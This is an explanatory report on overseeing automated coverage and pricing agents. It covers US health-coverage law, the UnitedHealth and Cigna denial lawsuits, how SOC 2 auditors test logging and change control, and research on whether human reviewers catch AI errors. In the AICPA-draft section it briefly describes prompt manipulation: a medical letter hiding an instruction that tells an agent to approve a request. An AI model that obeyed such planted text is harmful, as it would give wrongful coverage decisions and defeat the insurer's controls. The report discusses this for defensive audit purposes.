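California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has a similar rule for state-regulated health plans and insurers. Only a licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on data about a group. State regulators can inspect the tool.

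SB 1120 does not apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because federal law prevents states from regulating those plans as insurers. Federal rules require such a plan to consult a qualified health professional about a denial that involved a medical judgment, but only when the patient appeals.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care. Since May 2025, a rule under that section, 45 CFR 92.210, has required organisations that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider Section 1557 rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but its decision did not affect 92.210. If Agent A uses age to judge whether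 a hip replacement is worthwhile, the plan may need to examine how often it refuses older patients. The rule does not require a human reviewer, but having doctors check those refusals is one possible safeguard.

In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility or at home. The lawsuit concerns what happens when a prediction conflicts with a doctor's judgment. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, although his doctors thought he needed more.

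The families allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgment, and that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so, so that figure doesn't show what share of all denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company's own decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

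In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise, though the ruling did not decide that question.

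HIPAA's access logs could be useful evidence in a dispute like this, although HHS designed the rule to protect privacy. If a doctor is supposed to have reviewed a refusal, the log should show that the patient's file was opened under their login before the refusal went out. If it doesn't, the plan will have to explain how the doctor reached a decision. Critics have accused doctors at the insurer Cigna, for example, of signing off denials in bulk without opening patients' files. A log entry would be weaker evidence than a missing one, since a doctor can open a file without reading it.

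## How SOC 2 auditors test logging and review

A health plan that hires Agent A's vendor can't regularly check for itself whether the vendor reviews its logs or controls changes to the agent, so it will usually ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant has tested these practices. The insurer that uses Agent B may ask for one too. SOC 2 leaves the vendor a lot of freedom, so how useful the report is depends on the vendor's promises and the accountant's tests.

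### How an examination runs

The vendor first decides which of SOC 2's five categories the examination will cover. Amy Pawlicki, a vice-president of the AICPA, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that an examination can cover any one of them, all five or any combination. A vendor can therefore leave out processing integrity, the category closest to whether Agent A handles requests correctly, and still truthfully tell customers it has a SOC 2 report.

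Management then writes a description of the system, including its software, people, procedures and data. The description sets out the vendor's main promises to customers and the controls meant to ensure it keeps them. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.

The auditor must be a licensed accountant independent of the vendor. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the description and the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor could confirm in a Type 1 report that the vendor had a sensible procedure for reviewing Agent A's logs on 30 June, even if nobody had ever followed it. Memorial Healthcare System kept logs but, according to HHS, did not review them regularly. Only a Type 2 test is likely to find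 that kind of failure.

Auditors can ask staff how a control works, watch them carry it out, inspect the records it leaves, or repeat it themselves. Asking is the weakest test, because an engineer may describe how the procedure should work rather than how it does. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, a rushed or overly automated examination may rely too heavily on the client's word.

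A Type 2 report lists each control, the auditor's test and the result. If a control failed in a case the auditor looked at, the report lists an exception. The auditor decides whether the vendor still met the criterion despite the exception. If it did, the opinion at the front of the report can remain clean, and a customer who reads only the opinion will miss the exception listed later in the report.

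Pawlicki stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification, although it gives the same high level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. A badge on a website can't show which categories the auditor examined or what went wrong.

### The criteria that matter for automated decisions

The SOC 2 criteria from 2017 still applied in August 2026, together with points of focus from 2022, according to the security consultancy Tevora (2026). A point of focus is an illustration that helps the vendor and auditor interpret a criterion. The 2022 revision changed these illustrations but not the criteria (EY, 2022). A vendor's controls don't have to address every point of focus as long as they materially meet the criteria, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*.

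The criteria below matter most for the two agents. The examples in the last column do not come from the AICPA.

| Criterion | What the vendor must do | What an auditor might check |
|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Protect systems and information with access controls | Whether each agent has its own credential |
| CC6.2 | Authorise users before giving them access, and remove access that is no longer authorised | Whether the vendor cancelled the login of an employee who left |
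| CC6.3 | Limit access by role, considering least privilege and separation of duties | Whether Agent A can open psychiatric notes while handling a knee scan |
| CC7.2 | Monitor systems for anomalies and analyse them | An alert when Agent A opens ten times its usual number of files |
| CC7.3 | Evaluate security events and act on those that threaten its objectives | Notes on who examined the alert and what they concluded |
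| CC7.4 | Respond to security incidents under a defined programme | When the vendor disabled a stolen credential and told the health plan |
| CC8.1 | Authorise, test, approve and document changes | Approvals for a new model version or edited instructions |
| CC9.2 | Assess and manage risks from vendors and business partners | The vendor's review of the company that hosts its model |
| PI1.1 to PI1.5 | Define what correct processing means, and control inputs, processing, outputs and storage | Whether Agent B's prices follow its pricing specification |

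SOC 2 deals more directly with software identities than HIPAA does. Under one point of focus for CC6.1, a company identifies and authenticates both people and software before giving them access. Another covers cancelling the credentials of software that is no longer in use. An auditor could reasonably ask why Agent A and a second agent share an account. But points of focus are not requirements, so the shared account would not automatically breach the criterion.

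Monitoring under CC7.2 covers errors as well as attacks and natural disasters. Suppose Agent A starts refusing twice as many scans after an update but still opens only the files it is allowed to. Ordinary security software would probably not detect the change. The vendor could add an alert for the refusal rate, and an auditor could test it, but many vendors will think of CC7.2 only as a rule about intruders.

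If the vendor rents its model, CC9.2 requires it to manage the risks of relying on the host. However, the vendor's SOC 2 report may leave out the host's own controls, which auditors call the carve-out method, and list the controls the vendor assumes the host has. A health plan that wants to know whether the host protects the records it keeps of Agent A's inputs must also read the host's SOC 2 report. The vendor's report may also list steps the vendor assumes its customers take, such as telling it when an employee with access leaves.

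Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category most closely related to the decision itself. Its points of focus include keeping records of inputs, processing and outputs, which could provide much of an audit trail for a single price. But the auditor measures processing against the vendor's own objectives and specifications. If Agent B's specification contained a surcharge for women, the agent could apply it completely, accurately and on time. The auditor might notice the legal problem, but PI1 does not test whether a price is lawful or fair.

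### What the vendor decides for itself

The SOC 2 criteria set outcomes and leave the methods to the company, as the audit firm Baker Tilly explains in its guidance on AI. SOC 2 does not list the facts every log must contain, set a minimum retention period or impose a general duty to have a person review automated decisions. The auditor tests the controls the company has described.

A vendor that promises to keep logs for 90 days and does so will have no exception on that control. If another vendor promises a year but deletes its logs after eleven months, the auditor should report an exception, even though that vendor has kept far more useful records. The first vendor's 90 days would also fall short of the AI Act's six-month minimum if the logs came from Agent B.

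Companies therefore have a reason to promise little and word their controls vaguely. The accounting firm AAFCPAs warns in *SOC Reports* (2026) that broadly written controls may be easy to pass but provide little assurance. For example, almost any record of a review would satisfy "We review logs periodically." "A security engineer examines every high-priority alert within one working day and records the outcome" gives the auditor specific requirements to test.

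The auditor still has to judge whether the controls, as designed, are good enough to meet the criteria. A vendor that never looked at its alerts would struggle to meet CC7.2, however honestly it described the practice. If the vendor promises the health plan that a doctor will examine every refusal Agent A recommends, that promise can become one of the commitments the auditor tests its controls against. Without such a promise, the plan may learn nothing from a clean report about human review of refusals.

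### One control, from promise to evidence

Suppose the vendor promises that a person approves every change to an agent's instructions. A single new sentence, such as "recommend refusal if there are no physiotherapy notes", could affect thousands of patients. The approval control falls under CC8.1. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 points of focus make it critical that nobody can approve or test their own work. The vendor would therefore do better to promise that someone other than the author approves each change before release.

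The auditor would probably start by following one change from request to release to understand how the control works. The auditor would then turn to the population, the full list of changes made during the period, which might be 400 in a year.

The auditor should take the list of changes from the release log or the version history, because the vendor's approval system contains only changes that somebody submitted for approval. If an engineer edited Agent A's instructions directly on the server, the auditor could test every change in the approval system without finding the problem. The auditor should also check that the list is complete, for example by comparing the instructions that were live on a few dates with the latest version recorded as of each date.

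The auditor then picks a random sample, say 25 of the 400 changes. For each one, the vendor must produce the old and new text, the names of the author and approver, and the times of approval and release. Suppose 24 are in order. In the remaining case, an engineer changed Agent A's instructions at 23:10 on 14 March to fix a fault, and a manager approved the change at 9:05 the next morning.

The report might record the result like this:

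| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author approves each change to an agent's instructions before release | For 25 of 400 changes, compared the approver and time of approval with the release log | Exception: for 1 of the 25 changes, approval came about ten hours after release |

The vendor may well say this was an emergency. If its written procedure had allowed urgent fixes to be approved within 24 hours after release, there would have been no exception. An auditor would check how often the vendor used that allowance, because a team that calls half its changes urgent isn't really requiring approval before release.

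One exception in 25 suggests about 16 late or missing approvals in the whole population, but the true number could be much lower or higher. The auditor can test more changes or look for a second control that would have caught the problem. For example, the head of engineering might compare all releases with all approvals every Friday. If the auditor tests that check and finds it worked, the vendor may still meet CC8.1. Management can add an explanation to the report, but the auditor has usually not tested it.

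The test also can't show how carefully a manager reviewed a change, even with a larger sample. If a manager approved a long change after four seconds, the approval would still pass, because the control requires only an approval. The vendor could adopt a stricter control, such as requiring the approver to see the results of 50 test cases before deciding. The auditor could then check that the results existed and that the approver opened them, but not that the approver understood them.

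### What a sample can miss

Suppose 20 of the 400 changes, or 5%, have no approval at all. Each time the auditor picks a change at random, there is a 95% chance that it has one. The chance that all 25 do is

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

So the auditor has about a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong. For a population of 400, the chance is closer to 27%, because the auditor does not pick the same change twice.

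The table uses the same calculation for other failure rates and for a sample of 60.

| Share of changes without approval | Chance that a sample of 25 finds none | Chance that a sample of 60 finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

A sample of 25 is good at detecting a control that has broken down but can easily miss one that fails occasionally. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one missing approval, an auditor needs to sample 59 changes if 5% lack approval, and 299 if 1% do. If a sample of 25 contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

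The figure of 25 is only an example. Auditors use their judgment to choose a sample size, considering how risky a control is and how often it operates. Journal of Accountancy advises companies to ask about sampling before they hire an auditor. The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses at random. If the vendor picks the 25 changes, or the auditor takes them all from one quiet month, the numbers in the table are of little use.

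A missing approval matters much more for a new refusal rule, which could harm patients, than for a corrected spelling. An auditor who knows this can test every change to the refusal rules and a sample of the rest.

The auditor can often avoid sampling here because the release log and the approvals are both electronic, so a short program can compare them for all 400 changes. The vendor could also set its release software to block any change without an approval. The auditor would then check that the block works, who can bypass it, and whether anyone switched it off during the year. These tests are much more likely to catch an occasional failure than a sample of 25.

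### The AICPA's 2026 drafts

The AICPA announced a draft of new Trust Services Criteria on 28 October 2026, in a press release republished by Targeted News Service. The draft would reorganise the criteria, combine overlapping ones, remove those no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. The fullest press account is Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026).

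It also contains new points of focus on AI. Umesh lists AI governance, model monitoring, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data and the risks of automated decision-making. Others cover prompt manipulation and data poisoning, which are both attacks. In prompt manipulation, someone feeds a model text that makes it depart from its instructions. For example, a medical letter might contain a hidden instruction for Agent A to approve the request. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data.

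The new material on automated decision-making looks the most useful for human review. It could lead an auditor to ask who can correct Agent A's recommendations and what evidence shows that they do. But if points of focus keep their present status, they will guide the auditor and create no duty, so a vendor could still meet the criteria without having a person examine each decision.

The AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, so the proposed criteria may change. If approved, they would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, about four weeks after the AI Act's main duties begin for Agent B, although companies could adopt them earlier. A vendor whose examination covers the whole of 2028 would probably not have a report under the new criteria until early 2029, and its customers may want to ask about AI before then.

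KPMG's webcast announcement *The future of SOC reporting* describes an expected move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3 (a shorter report for the general public). The current criteria are worded generally, partly because auditors also use them for other kinds of examination.

In November the AICPA proposed a second update, this time to the criteria for describing a company's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Customers rely on this description to learn what the auditor examined. The current criteria, which date from 2018, call for the system's components and, in a Type 2 report, significant changes during the period that are relevant to the vendor's commitments. If the vendor replaced Agent A's model in June, its customers could therefore reasonably expect to find the change in the report. A vaguer description,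 such as "our platform uses machine learning", might not even show that there are two agents.

Some advice on AI and SOC 2 is now out of date. *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), from the SOC 2 examiner Schellman, still said after an April 2026 update that the AICPA had published no official requirements or guidance on the use of AI. The AICPA has now proposed some, but they are not yet binding.

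### Whether the existing criteria already cover AI

Many auditors would say that they could examine AI perfectly well before the October draft. Schellman points out that an AI system has logins, access controls and infrastructure like any other computer system, which auditors can examine in much the same way. Baker Tilly lists controls that a company could add under the current criteria, including restricting who can change or retrain a model, recording every model version, monitoring for a gradual decline in performance, and keeping traceable records of data flows and the system's interactions.

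The existing SOC 2 criteria are largely sufficient for access and changes. An edit to Agent A's instructions can matter as much as an edit to its code, and an auditor can test the approval of either in the same way.

The argument is weaker for the agent's output. A conventional program that correctly calculates a price from a fixed formula will normally give the same price for the same data tomorrow, but Agent B might quote the same applicant €310 on Monday and €335 on Tuesday. The vendor has to decide how much variation is acceptable and how often the agent may be wrong before the auditor can test whether it stayed within those limits. PI1 requires the vendor to define its processing objectives, but it sets no error rate. A vendor could choose an easy target or leave processing integrity out of the examination.

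The controls on Baker Tilly's list are also optional. A careful vendor will have most of them, and the auditor will test those, but a careless vendor may get through an examination on passwords, backups and staff training, with little attention to what its agents decide. The new points of focus would make this harder by giving auditors and customers a common list of questions to ask. Although the existing criteria can accommodate AI, the AICPA still has good reason to name the risks.

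### How far to trust a clean report

A clean report is also worth little if the auditor barely did the work, and the AICPA has warned about this repeatedly in 2026. Its main concern is companies that sell software for preparing for SOC 2 examinations. Their tools can collect evidence automatically from a vendor's systems, which replaces exchanging dozens of screenshots. But some of these companies promise results within weeks or even hours, and refer their customers to accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports.

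Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy in February that you could compare any five reports from some of these firms and find them identical apart from the client's logo. In April, Pawlicki described worse cases, in which software companies allegedly promised clean opinions and drafted standard reports that accountants then signed without doing any examination. She said such reports had no value, but that most companies hire credible firms and most firms use the technology properly.

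An auditor's business relationship with a tool company can cause problems even when the accountant does some work. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes contracts in which the tool company sets the examination fee, imposes a deadline or charges the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who gets most of its clients through one tool company may hesitate to report exceptions that would annoy that company. Guarantees of a "clean audit" or a "100% pass rate" may breach the profession's advertising rules, even if the tool company makes them. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) summarises the AICPA's view that a report has value only if the auditor decides independently what to examine and when, which evidence to collect and what to conclude.

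Most of these critics work for the profession's association or for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute. Journal of Accountancy itself mentions intense pressure on fees. The tool companies reply that they make SOC 2 more efficient and available to more businesses. *SOC 2 reports reimagined*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, argues that auditors who avoid the tools to keep the work "hard" miss a chance to create value. It predicts that examinations will keep getting easier, faster and cheaper.

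The defenders are right that a tool that compares all 400 changes with their approvals gives stronger evidence than an expensive accountant who looks at 25 screenshots. A low price or a quick report does not prove that anything is wrong. But a person still has to notice that the list of changes came from the approval system and omits direct edits, or that the vendor has no control that covers Agent B's pricing errors. A standard set of tests written for every software company is unlikely to catch either problem.

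The AICPA is relying on peer review, in which accountants inspect the work of other firms. In guidance issued in May, it told reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, will often compare about five examinations by different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests may show that the firm did not design its work around each client's risks. The reviewer should then treat the work as "nonconforming", meaning it did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm may have to change its quality management or pay outsiders to review its completed work.

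This should catch firms that copy the same report for everyone, at least among those enrolled in peer review, but it will be slower to help a health plan that has to choose a vendor next month. The plan can check for itself whether the system description includes Agent A, whether the examination covered processing integrity, and how the auditor obtained the list of changes. It can also ask the vendor for the approval record for one change to Agent A that the plan has noticed in daily use. A vendor whose controls work as described should be able to find that record within minutes.

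## Whether human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems

In 2022, doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in March 2023 from internal company records. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, one of Cigna's doctors signed the denial. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

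The recorded times make it very hard to believe that the doctors considered these claims. They may have reviewed some carefully, but not many, because spending two minutes on just 1% of the claims would have taken all 100 hours. The paperwork still showed that a person had reviewed the claims, so an auditor who checked only for signatures would have found nothing wrong. The denial letter that ProPublica examined carried a medical director's signature, and a company spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each director had handled, including one with 121,000 denials in two months.

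Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx applies only after treatment and to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that it uses no AI. Cigna also said that a physician individually reviews each unmatched claim, with at most 50 sent at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. The reply does not explain the 1.2-second figure, and the 94% figure does not address the dispute, which is about how doctors handled the remaining claims.

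Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 and accuse its doctors of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). A federal judge in California dismissed part of the case in March 2025 and let the rest continue (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Cigna's plan documents had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Hilton (*California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, 2025) quotes the judge rejecting Cigna's reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

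That ruling rested on the patients' allegations, which they still have to prove. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides. They proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can be a class action. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

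### What happens when the advice is wrong

PxDx reviewers had almost no time, so their case can't show how well people review when they have time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making faulty systems seem safe to use. Green wanted public bodies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system.

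Psychologists had studied automation bias long before that. A 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. More recent experiments have tested professionals who work with AI.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant did well. About a third worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a system that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,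 Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how an applicant's sex affected the grade.

The warning didn't prevent discrimination. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

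Yet even when the system clearly favored one applicant, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A biased system can therefore change the results for a whole group even if its users often disagree with it. The stakes were low, since participants earned about €5 each. A recruiter who will have to work with the new colleague may take more care.

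Medical trials can measure missed errors more directly, because the researchers know the right diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

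Doctors offered only sound advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for doctors offered advice with errors in three of the six cases. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone saw the errors.

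These doctors had over twelve minutes per case, had relevant training and were free to ignore the advice. But the conditions were artificial because half of the recommendations were wrong. If errors were rarer in practice, the average damage would be smaller, but doctors who seldom saw an error might also watch less closely.

Showing reviewers how a system reached its answer doesn't reliably help them catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

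### People who approve an agent's actions

An AI agent can ask for approval many times during one task, which makes careful review harder to sustain. The best data come from programming, where an agent may ask a developer before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of such requests. They reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole task.

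Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be sensible. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had an outside firm run sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approvals with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

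Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the rest. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey can't establish the cause of that last result. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

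Some users stop reviewing. New users of Anthropic's agent let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's account of a company study. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these 105, the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

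For Agent A, the equivalent would be requiring a nurse to approve every database query. The log would contain thousands of approvals, but few would prove that the nurse had thought about the patient. It would probably be better to ask for the nurse's approval once, after the agent has gathered the evidence and before it recommends a refusal.

People who review logs afterwards can also miss errors. Software practitioners in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on agents' logs and reasoning records because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. A complete log is still useful for investigating a specific incident, but having one doesn't mean that anyone reads it day to day.

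### When review helped

Human review sometimes corrects errors. In one of the PxDx denials, Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Doctors have also used AI to catch their own mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

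The sources made wrong advice more dangerous. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought a source supported the AI gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no such support. Links to medical letters can make Agent B's prices easier for an insurer to check, but only if the underwriter notices when a letter doesn't support the surcharge.

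Reviewers probably benefit from answering before they see the software's answer, since they can then compare the two. Answering first also leaves a useful record of what they thought on their own. But every doctor in that experiment answered first, so it can't show how much the order mattered. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

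In a trial with lung pathologists, the AI's errors rarely caused harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that only 12 observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting its error. Pathologists can check the AI's answer against the tissue, but an underwriter who sees only Agent B's summary of a medical letter has no independent evidence to check it against.

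A warning about a particular case can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The method may fail when the three other models all miss the same error.

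Nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but having more time does not always prevent errors. The doctors in Pakistan had twelve minutes per case and still did worse when the advice was wrong. There is less evidence on feedback. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they were never told whether they or the AI had been right, and they wanted guidance on when to overrule it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, but the experiment did not test whether this works.

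Participants in all of these experiments could reject the advice without answering to a manager. Employees often have less freedom to do so than their role suggests. Cigna's medical directors had the formal power to decide, but they also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. The recruiters and bankers interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Experiments may therefore overestimate how often employees would overrule a system that their employer wants to use.

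### Records that can show whether review is real

The legal tests in earlier sections depend on whether a reviewer had real influence. Four kinds of record can help an organisation prove that influence, though each can be misleading on its own.

A very short review time is the best evidence that a review did not happen, although an experienced reviewer can settle an easy case quickly. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because the file may have stayed open during lunch. The log should show when the reviewer opened each document and when they decided. If managers set a minimum of three minutes, some staff will wait three minutes before clicking. Comparing times across reviewers and types of case is more useful than looking at a single average.

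**The override rate**, the share of outputs that reviewers change, can hide very different results. Suppose two insurers each review 1,000 prices:

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prices from the software | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong prices that reviewers correct | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors caught | 100% | 10% |

Both insurers would report the same override rate, although the second insurer's reviewers miss nine errors out of ten. An insurer would need a blind second review of a sample, as described in the GDPR section, to tell which situation it was in. A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals often went against the fair system's advice, partly to follow their own discriminatory preferences.

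Written reasons show what a reviewer considered, provided the reviewer wrote them. An auditor can check "The physiotherapy ended in March, so the six-week requirement is met" against the file, but "I agree with the recommendation" could apply to any case. Software can find reasons that recur word for word, but staff can avoid detection by asking a language model for 50 differently worded ones. Many systems require a reason only when someone overrules them, which makes agreeing quicker. Asking for a short reason either way, at least for a sample of cases, would remove that incentive.

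**Planted errors**, like AESIA's "forced error", are the most direct test. Airports have long tested baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An insurer could put 50 wrong prices into the underwriters' queue over a month and block them from reaching customers. If the underwriters catch 40, the detection rate is 80%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. When the override rate is low, a high detection rate suggests that the software is accurate, while a low one suggests that nobody is paying attention.

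Testing reviewers with planted errors is misleading if the errors are too obvious. Underwriters who catch a premium of €31,000 a month may still miss a surcharge based on a misread diagnosis. Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. The tests cover only mistakes that someone thought to plant, though an insurer can reduce this problem by reusing real errors from past complaints.

Successful appeals also provide examples of real errors but, as in the UnitedHealth case, are a poor measure of how many there are. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

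### How much review an organisation can afford

If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviewing each one takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day. If an employee can review cases for six hours a day, that requires 84 reviewers. The table compares this with alternatives.

| What people review | Cases a day | Time per case | Hours a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
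| Every decision | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 500 | 84 |
| Every refusal, if 8% are refusals | 800 | 3 minutes | 40 | 7 |
| A random 2% | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 | 9 |
| Every decision, at the PxDx average | 10,000 | 1.2 seconds | 3.3 | 1 |

Reviewing only refusals protects the people most likely to suffer from an error, and some US rules on denying care already require a health professional's review. But it misses wrongful approvals, such as payment for a treatment that could harm the patient. It also doesn't suit Agent B, which sets a price for everyone, so the insurer would have to decide which prices to review.

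Reviewing a random sample gives reviewers more time for each case and provides an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it rarely helps a person who received a wrong decision. If 5% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a 2% sample will contain about 10 of the 500 errors each day. The organisation could instead send reviewers the decisions with the lowest confidence scores. That would find more errors for the same effort, as long as wrong decisions tend to have low scores. A random sample is still necessary to find errors with high scores.

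Companies object that proper review can cost more than the decision is worth. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped to create PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of every rejection would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refused claim. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna would probably have lost money on those refusals if it had properly reviewed them.

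But Cigna could also have kept paying for the test. If an organisation can't afford to review its refusals properly, it can let the software approve cases, and refuse only those that a person has time to examine.

An outsider can often spot a shortage of reviewers without opening any files. If a company says people review all 10,000 of its daily decisions, and its staff list shows ten reviewers working six hours a day, each decision gets less than 22 seconds on average.

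## Why auditors ask for evidence on each agent

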